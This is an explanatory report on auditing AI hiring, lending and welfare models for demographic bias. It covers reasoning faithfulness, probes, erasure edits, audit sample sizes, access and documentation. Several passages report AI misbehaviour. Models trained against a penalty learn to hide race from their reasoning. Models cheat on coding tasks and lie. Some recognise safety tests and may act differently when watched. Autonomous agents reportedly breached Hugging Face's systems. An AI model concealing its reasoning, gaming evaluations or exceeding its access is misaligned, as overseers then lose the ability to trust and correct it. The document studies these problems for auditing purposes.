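If the lender penalised the model for mentioning race in its reasoning, training would favour using race without mentioning it. The decisions would still be biased, but the reasoning would no longer show evidence of the bias. To change the decisions, the lender could penalise the model whenever it treats two applications differently because of the applicant's name. The lender would also need to stop rewarding the model for reproducing the biased decisions.

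### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning can still help an auditor despite these results. Most of the 12 models Young tested acknowledged hints far more often than the two in the 2025 study. *CoT Monitoring* also reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating on coding tasks than watching only its actions and outputs. This worked even when a weaker model, GPT-4o, checked the reasoning of o3-mini.

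*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt. An explanation may omit one influence and still describe the others correctly. For example, a model may say it counted an applicant's debts against them, and it may really have done so. But in a bias audit, the omitted influence may be the only one in dispute.

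METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks perfect faithfulness is too high a standard for most safety work. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether a model's reasoning contains enough information to monitor the model in practice, and concludes that it might. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning. When a task was hard enough that the model needed the scratchpad, the reasoning almost always revealed how the model had used the hint.

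A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes each piece of text, so if a loan decision requires adding up eight debts in different currencies, the model may have to write down subtotals to get the right answer. An auditor can then see whether it used the wrong exchange rate.

A model does not need a scratchpad to react to a name. It could rate an applicant slightly lower because of their name and still write accurate calculations about their debts. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even when a model needs written reasoning to reach its answer, that reasoning may not contain everything the model uses. Written reasoning is therefore better at revealing a complicated scheme or a mistaken calculation than a small preference for one group.

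### Admissions and silence

Some models discuss race openly. For one race-related detail, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions decisions, Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as a reason for admission because it "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

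When a language model's reasoning cites race as a ground for its decision, an auditor has strong evidence that the model used race and can confirm this with a paired test. The decision may still have depended on race if the reasoning calls it irrelevant, because that statement shows only that the model detected race.

An explanation that doesn't mention race is weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that race influenced a decision. Suppose also that the model's explanations mention race in 12% of the decisions that race influences, about the rate for religion in the loan experiment, and in 1% of other decisions. An explanation that mentions race then raises the probability to 92%, but one that doesn't lowers it only to 47%.

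Reading more of the model's explanations might not help an auditor, because training could have made the model leave race out of all of them. The auditor would learn more by changing the applicant's name and comparing the model's decisions.

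## Looking for the attribute inside the model

A language model's written reasoning can leave out an applicant's race even when race affected the decision. An auditor with white-box access can look for race or sex in the model's internal activity instead.

### Reading internal activity with a probe

A neural network processes an application in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using the model's weights and passes a new list to the next layer. These lists are the model's internal activity. Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, has 18 layers, and each layer produces 2,048 numbers for every piece of text.

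Information about an applicant's sex may be spread across many of these numbers, so auditors look for it with a probe, a small model that they train on the activity of the larger one:

1. Run the model on 2,000 résumés from people whose sex is known, and save the numbers from one layer.
2. Train the probe on half of the résumés. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and predicts "woman" if the total is above a cutoff.
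3. Test the probe on the other half.

If half of the applicants are women, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a probe that is right 90% of the time shows that the layer carries information about sex. The probe's weights also define a direction, a pattern of changes to the layer's numbers that makes the probe more likely to predict "woman".

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either the mood of a message or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that race was unrelated to the right answer. New classifiers could still predict the author's race from the networks' activity, with 64.5% accuracy for the mood networks and 71.5% for the mention networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Race was unusually easy to detect because the dataset's race labels were based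 partly on dialect.

### Why a successful probe can mislead

Elazar and Goldberg inferred that the decisions of such networks probably depend on demographic attributes. A probe cannot establish this, because a network may contain information that it does not use. Gichoya and colleagues also used a probe, a new final layer trained to predict race from medical images, and Glocker and colleagues raised the same objection to it.

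A probe can also succeed because of what it learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, while studying whether a language model's activity reveals parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

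They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large neural network probe could memorise random labels nearly as well. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about what the language model had learned.

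An auditor could adapt this check to résumés by giving each first name a random label. If a probe predicts the random labels almost as well as it predicts sex, it may have memorised which names belong to women. Testing the probe on names that were not in its training data would help to show whether it has.

Researchers disagree about how to design a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's version differs too much from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's label.

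### Why a failed probe can mislead

A linear probe can miss information that the model can use. The inputs u and v from the earlier example reveal the protected attribute only when combined. Suppose one layer of a network holds u and v as separate numbers, and the next layer calculates whether they differ. A linear probe trained in the usual way would do no better than chance on the first layer but be right 90% of the time on the second.

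Early attempts to remove protected attributes ran into a similar problem. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversarial training, in which a second model, the adversary, learns to predict race from a network's activity while the network learns to make it fail. In one experiment the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, so race seemed to be gone. But a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same messages, predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on messages that neither model had seen. The network had learned to make one adversary fail without removing all the information about race.

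Gonen and Goldberg (*Lipstick on a Pig*, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They examined two methods for removing gender bias and found that both mostly hid it. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to other words that people associate with women.

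### What erasing a direction guarantees

An auditor can test whether a model uses an attribute by removing it from the model's internal activity and seeing whether the decisions change. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced a removal method that provably makes the average activity the same in every group while changing the activity as little as possible.

Suppose a layer produces two uncorrelated numbers, which average 1 and 4 for men and 3 and 4 for women. If there are equally many men and women, LEACE replaces everyone's first number with 2 and leaves the second alone. The general formula is:

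r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the model's activity for one person and μ is the average for everyone. W rescales the activity so that its numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

After this change, no linear predictor can do better than giving everyone the same prediction. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activity, which is now the same for men and women. Under the usual ways of scoring errors, any other variation in its predictions can only add to the error.

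The guarantee applies only to the data used to calculate the change, and new applicants may differ. It also covers only averages, and groups with the same average can have different distributions. Suppose a number is 0 for every man, 1 for 80% of women and −4 for the other 20%. The average is 0 for both groups, but if there are equal numbers of men and women, someone who guessed "woman" whenever the number was above 0.5 would be right 90% of the time.

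LEACE also does not remove information that only a non-linear model can detect. Because u and v already have the same averages in both groups, LEACE would leave them unchanged, and a neural network could still recover the attribute for 90% of people.

### Differences that remain among similar people

Equal averages across all applicants do not ensure equal averages among applicants with the same outcome. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan. After erasure, a linear score must have the same average in both groups. If borrowers who repay averaged r in each group and those who default averaged d, then:

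0.8r + 0.2d = 0.6r + 0.4d

This is true only if r = d, and then the score no longer helps to predict repayment. Any score that does help must treat the groups differently. For example, borrowers who repay could average 10 in group A and 12 in group B, while defaulters average 0 and 2. Both groups then average 8, but a probe trained only on people who repaid could use the score to help tell the groups apart.

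In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result and test it on images. In one experiment, they used LEACE to hide whether a patient's X-ray showed a chest tube, which was closely associated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Their attempts to detect the tube across all patients then did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but they could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. They also point out that a linear probe performing at chance on the data used to fit LEACE doesn't show that the removal worked, because the method guarantees that result.

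Belrose and colleagues' own test shows why these remaining differences matter for fairness. They used the language model BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies, and compared how often its predictions were correct for women and men in each profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the final classifier on the model's activity after erasure raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. An organisation that erases an attribute and then retrains its model therefore has to measure the gap again.

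### Separating the attribute from other damage

An edit may also change decisions by damaging the model in other ways. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues compared erasing information about parts of speech from several language models with erasing random directions. One version of Meta's LLaMA model had a prediction error of 0.69 bits per byte of text, and erasing random directions left it unchanged. Erasing the part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the error to 1.73, so the model relied on that information. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the information mattered.

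They also found that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT had the largest effect in layer 11, although previous research had found that linear probes detected this information best in earlier layers. An auditor who edited only the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore miss the layer where the information matters most.

### Bias that appeared under realistic conditions

Karvonen and Marks applied this kind of edit to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

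In simple tests, these instructions reduced the differences between groups to almost nothing. The researchers then added the kind of detail an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The bias returned:

- Mistral Small 24B went from a gap of 2 percentage points in interview rates to one of 11 points, in favour of Black candidates.
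- With details about Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.
- Asking the commercial models to reason first removed those gaps, but they came back when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.

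Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing them made little difference. The gaps may not run in the same direction for other hiring decisions, since Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men.

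To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal activity of four models whose weights are public: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. They ran each model on a separate set of artificial examples and calculated the average difference in activity between Black and White people, and between men and women. This gave them a direction, u, for each attribute. They then changed the activity, v, at every layer:

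v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the activity's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were 1 and 3, the edit would move every applicant to 2. Setting the position to zero instead had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in the tests where the models had not been biased. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma-2, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. General damage to the models is therefore unlikely to explain why the gaps shrank.

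The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. These colleges may differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students, but an edit based on racial differences in other examples greatly reduced the gap, which is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race.

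The experiment was still simpler than real hiring, since the prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions and the tests covered only two racial groups. But an auditor who ran only the simple test would have missed most of the bias.

### Whether a race direction works in another task

The edits in that study worked on résumés very different from the examples used to create them. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They wrote artificial applications for university places and jobs, with names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant.

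The researchers searched for a set of directions in the model's internal activity that affected its decisions as race did, rather than comparing averages. They copied one applicant's activity along those directions into another applicant's, then checked whether the decision matched the one the model would have made with the names swapped. For Gemma, the best match was 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring. The set contained 500 directions, almost a quarter of the 2,048 available.

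Nguyen and Tan measured bias by how much decisions varied between races for applicants with the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. Giving every applicant the average activity along the race directions reduced Gemma's score for admissions from 13.54 to 5.75. They then used directions learned from admissions in three new settings:

| New setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
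|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4 points |
| Admissions, with the profile in a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37 points |
| Admissions, with race stated explicitly | 22.32 | 4.83 | +21 points |

Gemma's bias score fell in all three new settings, but only the first result is a clear success. With the bulleted list, Gemma rejected about 96% of applicants after the edit, which left little room for differences between races. When the prompt stated race explicitly, averaging all of the layer's activity worked almost as well, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race directions. For LLaMA, the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

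The bulleted prompt also described the university as accepting 20% of applicants instead of 1%, so the layout alone may not have caused the failure. Karvonen and Marks's edits carried over better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show why. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the end of the prompt. An employer that relies on such an edit should retest it whenever the prompt changes, and check acceptance rates as well as the gap between groups.

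### How developers use these tools

AI companies now use their models' internal activity to monitor them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

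Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that learns to do this without examples of correct explanations. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's main concern is misconduct by the models, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A slight preference for one group of applicants could be harder to detect.

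### When an edit changes nothing

If an edit aimed at sex changes a model's decisions, and a random edit of the same size does not, an auditor has good evidence that the model used information about sex in those cases. If the decisions stay the same, the model may still have used it.

The model described earlier adds $1 to the charge when u and v differ, so people with the protected attribute pay $0.80 more on average. If an auditor applied LEACE to the layer that holds u and v separately, every charge would stay the same, because the averages of u and v already match between people with and without the attribute. The auditor might conclude that the model ignores the attribute. If the auditor instead applied LEACE to the next layer, where the model has calculated whether u and v differ, everyone would pay the same charge.

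A probe can show that a lender's model contains information about sex, and an edit can show that the model used that information in the cases tested. A failed search with either method does not prove that the model ignores sex, because ruling out any use of that information would require testing every layer, every form the information could take and every kind of applicant.

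## How much access and data an audit needs, and how long its result holds

No auditor can test every kind of applicant, so an audit has to generalise from a sample. A finding of "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was too small to detect one.

### How many people a comparison needs

An auditor can calculate the necessary sample size before collecting any data. Most choose 95% confidence, the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real gap of a given size 80% of the time. If the true selection rates are s₁ and s₂, and p is their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

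n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂))]² / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 1.96 is the threshold for z that auditors often use alongside the four-fifths rule. If z averaged 1.96, about half of all samples would fall below it by chance. Adding 0.84 reduces that share to 20%.

| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 390 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,600 |
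| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,700 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. The first and last rows have the same impact ratio, but the last needs 17 times as many people because its gap is only one percentage point. Disparities are therefore hardest to detect at employers that reject nearly everyone.

With only 30 people in each group, an auditor would detect the gap between 50% and 40% about 12% of the time, so finding no gap in such a small test is very weak evidence of equal treatment.

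### Combining attributes

An auditor who wants to know how a model treats older Black women has to divide the sample further. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. With 390 people in each combination, the sample is 15,600 people if all the combinations are equally common. If one combination makes up 0.5% of applicants, the auditor needs 78,000 applicants to find 390 of its members.

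Correcting for the extra false alarms requires an even larger sample. If the auditor compares each of 39 groups with the fortieth, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 39, which raises the number of people needed in each group from 390 to about 810. Pooling data from several jobs would provide more people, but can hide disparities or create false ones.

### Choosing each query from earlier answers

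An auditor who can query the model directly may need fewer cases. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a cutoff, which could be any of 1,000 values. The auditor queries an income in the middle of the range, and the answer rules out half of the possible cutoffs. Repeating this on the remaining range finds the cutoff in at most ten queries, because ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 values. The auditor can then calculate the approval rate of any group whose incomes are known. Estimating one group's rate to within a percentage point from a random sample could take about 9,600 queries.

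Yan and Zhang (2022) developed a general version of this approach in *Active Fairness Auditing*. With random sampling, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. Their auditor instead keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far and picks queries that narrow the range of possible gaps between groups. It stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap.

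The method requires the auditor to know what type of model the company uses. Finding the best queries also takes too much computation, so Yan and Zhang designed a faster approximation. Neither version is practical for a large language model, because too many models could fit the same answers.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted the idea to language models. They train two smaller models that roughly reproduce the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that still fits those answers and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the audited model on the texts where the two smaller models disagree most, and repeats the process.

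The study compared this method with stratified sampling, which draws a random sample from each group, and measured the gap as the difference in AUC between groups. The two audited models were a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made biased and GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's professions from biographies.

| Model | Acceptable error | Queries with adaptive choice | Queries with stratified sampling |
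|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving in queries was enormous for the artificial model and much smaller for the commercial one, GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's actual gap was between about 0.02 and 0.045, so an audit with an error of 0.05 could not reliably detect it. The method reduces the number of queries but not the need for records. In both tests, the auditor chose from about 50,000 texts and already knew the correct answer and the relevant group for each one.

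Adaptive methods can also cover several groups at once. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) have the company compare its model's outputs for people from different groups without revealing each person's result, which makes the model harder for an auditor to copy. After 1,000 queries, their estimates were generally more accurate than those of simpler methods, although an auditor who reconstructed the model exactly could do even better.

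### What more access buys

Companies often resist giving auditors access to a model's internal activity because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from that access compared with more data or more computing power. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things:

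- Access: the network saw only the audited model's output, or also its raw scores and one or more of its internal layers.
- Data: the number of queries or transcripts.
- Computing power: the size of the auditing network.

They tested every combination on three tasks and ran each one 64 times.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger auditing network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

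The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs to measure it. A larger network helps partly because of the audit method, since an auditor who simply averaged each group's results would need very little computing power.

In the second task, a developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor had submitted. An auditor who saw only predictions could not tell these false reports from honest ones, because the false reports were also plausible answers. The AUC stayed at about 0.50, the level of guessing, no matter how many queries or how large a network the auditor used.

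Raw scores increased the AUC by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retained more information about the case. Together, the two layers added more than the raw scores did, but the average AUC still reached only about 0.7, so many false reports would go undetected.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The table shows the average AUC:

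| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A single internal layer was worth more than 30 times as much data. Further layers added little, except for Mistral's model.

With full access and all the data, the detectors' AUC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training examples but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. On these lies, the detectors did no better than guessing for two of the language models. More training data usually made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse. The detectors may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie instead of lying in general. An auditor could not assume that a detector trained this way would recognise a hiring model that misstated its reasons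 without being told to.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. Their exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources.

### Whether black-box access is enough

These results complicate the argument Casper and colleagues make in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that a model has too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try, and an ordinary test set can miss rare failures. An auditor who sees only the final output also cannot tell whether the model itself behaved well or a separate filter corrected it.

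Casper and colleagues also note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test in advance can change the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the bias. With access to training data and documentation, an auditor can trace a disparity to a particular dataset or design decision.

Much of this is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' first result. Outputs can be enough to measure an average gap, but an auditor may need more to find rare failures, explain a gap or check whether the answers are genuine.

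In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They also see advantages in it, because the same test works on any type of model and shows how the actual system behaves. But the test shows this only if the answers come from the system people use, and an auditor with only predictions could not verify that in the second task.

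Auditors can get fuller access without being given a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their own analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or in a secure research facility, with legal agreements to protect confidential information.

### What a cryptographic proof certifies

Cryptography offers another way to check a company's answers without seeing its model. Goyal and colleagues cite two papers on "trustless" audits of this kind. A lender could proceed as follows:

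1. It publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that reveals nothing about the weights. The lender cannot later substitute different weights without breaking the match.
2. The lender and the auditor agree on a test dataset and a calculation, such as the impact ratio. If the dataset is confidential, the lender commits to that too.
3. The lender runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the committed model, applied to those data, has an impact ratio of, for example, 0.85.
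4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof shows that the lender did the calculation correctly with that model and data. It does not show that the data resemble the lender's applicants, that the group labels are right or that the impact ratio is the right measure. For example, a lender could produce a valid proof of a 0.85 ratio using a dataset with hardly any poor applicants.

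It also does not show that the lender uses the committed model for actual loans. To show that, the lender would have to prove that the committed model produced each decision, or the auditor would have to check a random sample of decisions. Such proofs could prevent the false reports in the second task, because a report based on a different case would fail the check. But producing a proof takes much more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

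### The same model with different applicants

Even a perfectly accurate audit describes one version of a model and one population. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of homeowners and 40% of renters, whatever group they belong to. At first, half of each group rents. After the lender advertises in new areas, 20% of applicants from group A rent and 80% of those from group B do:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
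|---|---|---|---|
| Original applicants | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| New applicants | 72% | 48% | 0.67 |

The lender has changed nothing in the model, but an audit of the original applicants no longer describes its effects.

An audit's result can also stop holding when the model changes. Suppose an auditor queries a lender's model about 1,000 of a group's 2,000 members, and it approves 500 of them. An updated model could give the same 1,000 answers and refuse everyone else, which would lower the group's approval rate from about 50% to 25%. Yan and Zhang therefore distinguish an accurate estimate from a "manipulation-proof" one, which would stay accurate for any model of the same type that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. A manipulation-proof estimate can require more queries.

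### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's experience shows that an audit result can fail to hold in live use. The city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished a joint investigation by three news organisations.

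The city took many precautions. It chose an interpretable type of model with 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. An advisory council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to remove some inputs, but still asked it to abandon the project.

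The city also chose to define fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of everyone in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that this choice affected which group the first model appeared to be biased against. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing that warranted investigation, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

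The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. To correct the bias by nationality, it changed how much each case counted in training. Cases that had warranted investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. Cases that had not warranted investigation received the opposite adjustment. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the bias by nationality.

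The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in 2023, and the bias changed direction:

| Who or what flagged applicants | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%) and people with non-Western nationalities (nearly twice as often) |
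| Corrected model, past applications | Men, but with little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The model also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the pilot in November 2023. By its own estimate, it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating.

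Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. This mismatch may explain why the model flagged too many people, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the pilot's result. If the true rates of wrongful flagging were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, or 22% higher, an auditor would need about 3,200 people of each sex to detect the difference reliably. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the auditor would need about 1,400 of each sex, but the whole pilot had fewer than 1,600 applicants. The pilot therefore gave the city good reason to doubt its earlier result but did not prove that the new pattern would last.

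Data protection law also limited the outside investigation. The city could not share individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers but could not rule it out, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals covered characteristics such as gender and citizenship separately, so the journalists could not use them to check an adviser's concern that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against women with a migration background.

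After the pilot, the city returned to human caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city's public *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register now marks the model as out of use, but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not mention the pilot's results.

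### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can detect when they are being tested. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic, the model's developer, concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic.

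These were general safety tests, so they do not show that models hide racial or gender bias from auditors. But a hiring model that recognised a paired test could treat the two applicants more equally than it would in ordinary use. Adding more artificial résumés would not correct this error, because the model could recognise all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be weighed alongside findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

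An auditor can reduce the risk by altering copies of real applications, mixing them with ordinary ones and submitting them through the employer's normal system. The auditor can also compare the test results with the model's past decisions about real applicants. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test, although it could also arise because the two sets of applicants differ.

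## What documentation and required audits establish

An audit result means little unless the reader knows which version of the model the auditor tested, whose applications the auditor used and what access the auditor had. Researchers have designed standard documents to record such details, and some laws now require companies to publish them.

### Three documents for one model

A datasheet describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component. Its questions cover why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for and who maintains it.

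*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed model cards, in which developers report a trained model's intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. It recommended breaking down the results by group, including combinations such as older women.

An audit card describes the evaluation itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. It also recommends that auditors justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

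Short versions for the hypothetical online lender might contain these entries:

| Document | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Contents | 100,000 past personal loans; no refused applicants |
| Datasheet | Known gap | Many repaid payday loans are missing |
| Model card | Intended use | Personal loans, not mortgages |
| Model card | Attributes left out | Race and sex |
| Model card | Results | Approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B; impact ratio 0.70 |
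| Model card | Not tested | Combinations of sex and age |
| Audit card | Auditor | Outside firm, chosen and paid by the lender |
| Audit card | Scope | Version 3 of the model; approvals but not interest rates |
| Audit card | Access | Outputs for 2,000 applications; no weights |
| Audit card | Expires | When the lender retrains the model, or the share of renters changes by 10 points |

### What the entries prove

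These entries are a record that the lender can be held to. If the lender starts using the model for mortgages, a regulator can point to the intended use on the card. If the share of renters among applicants doubles, the recorded figure provides a baseline, and the audit card shows that the old result no longer applies. A borrower who was overcharged can see that the auditor did not examine interest rates.

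The documents do not prove that any entry is true. The lender could have chosen an unusual month for its test or miscounted the approvals. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are hard to verify, and note that other fields deal with false disclosures through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. An entry can also become misleading over time, as Amsterdam's register entry for its welfare model did.

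Even an honest entry covers only what it describes. The lender's card does not show how the model treats older women, because nobody tested that. It lists the attributes left out of the model but does not describe how the model combines the remaining thousand inputs.

The entries on access and independence can change how much weight a finding deserves. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A reader who knew only that outsiders had investigated would probably assume the investigation was more thorough.

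### How much companies disclose

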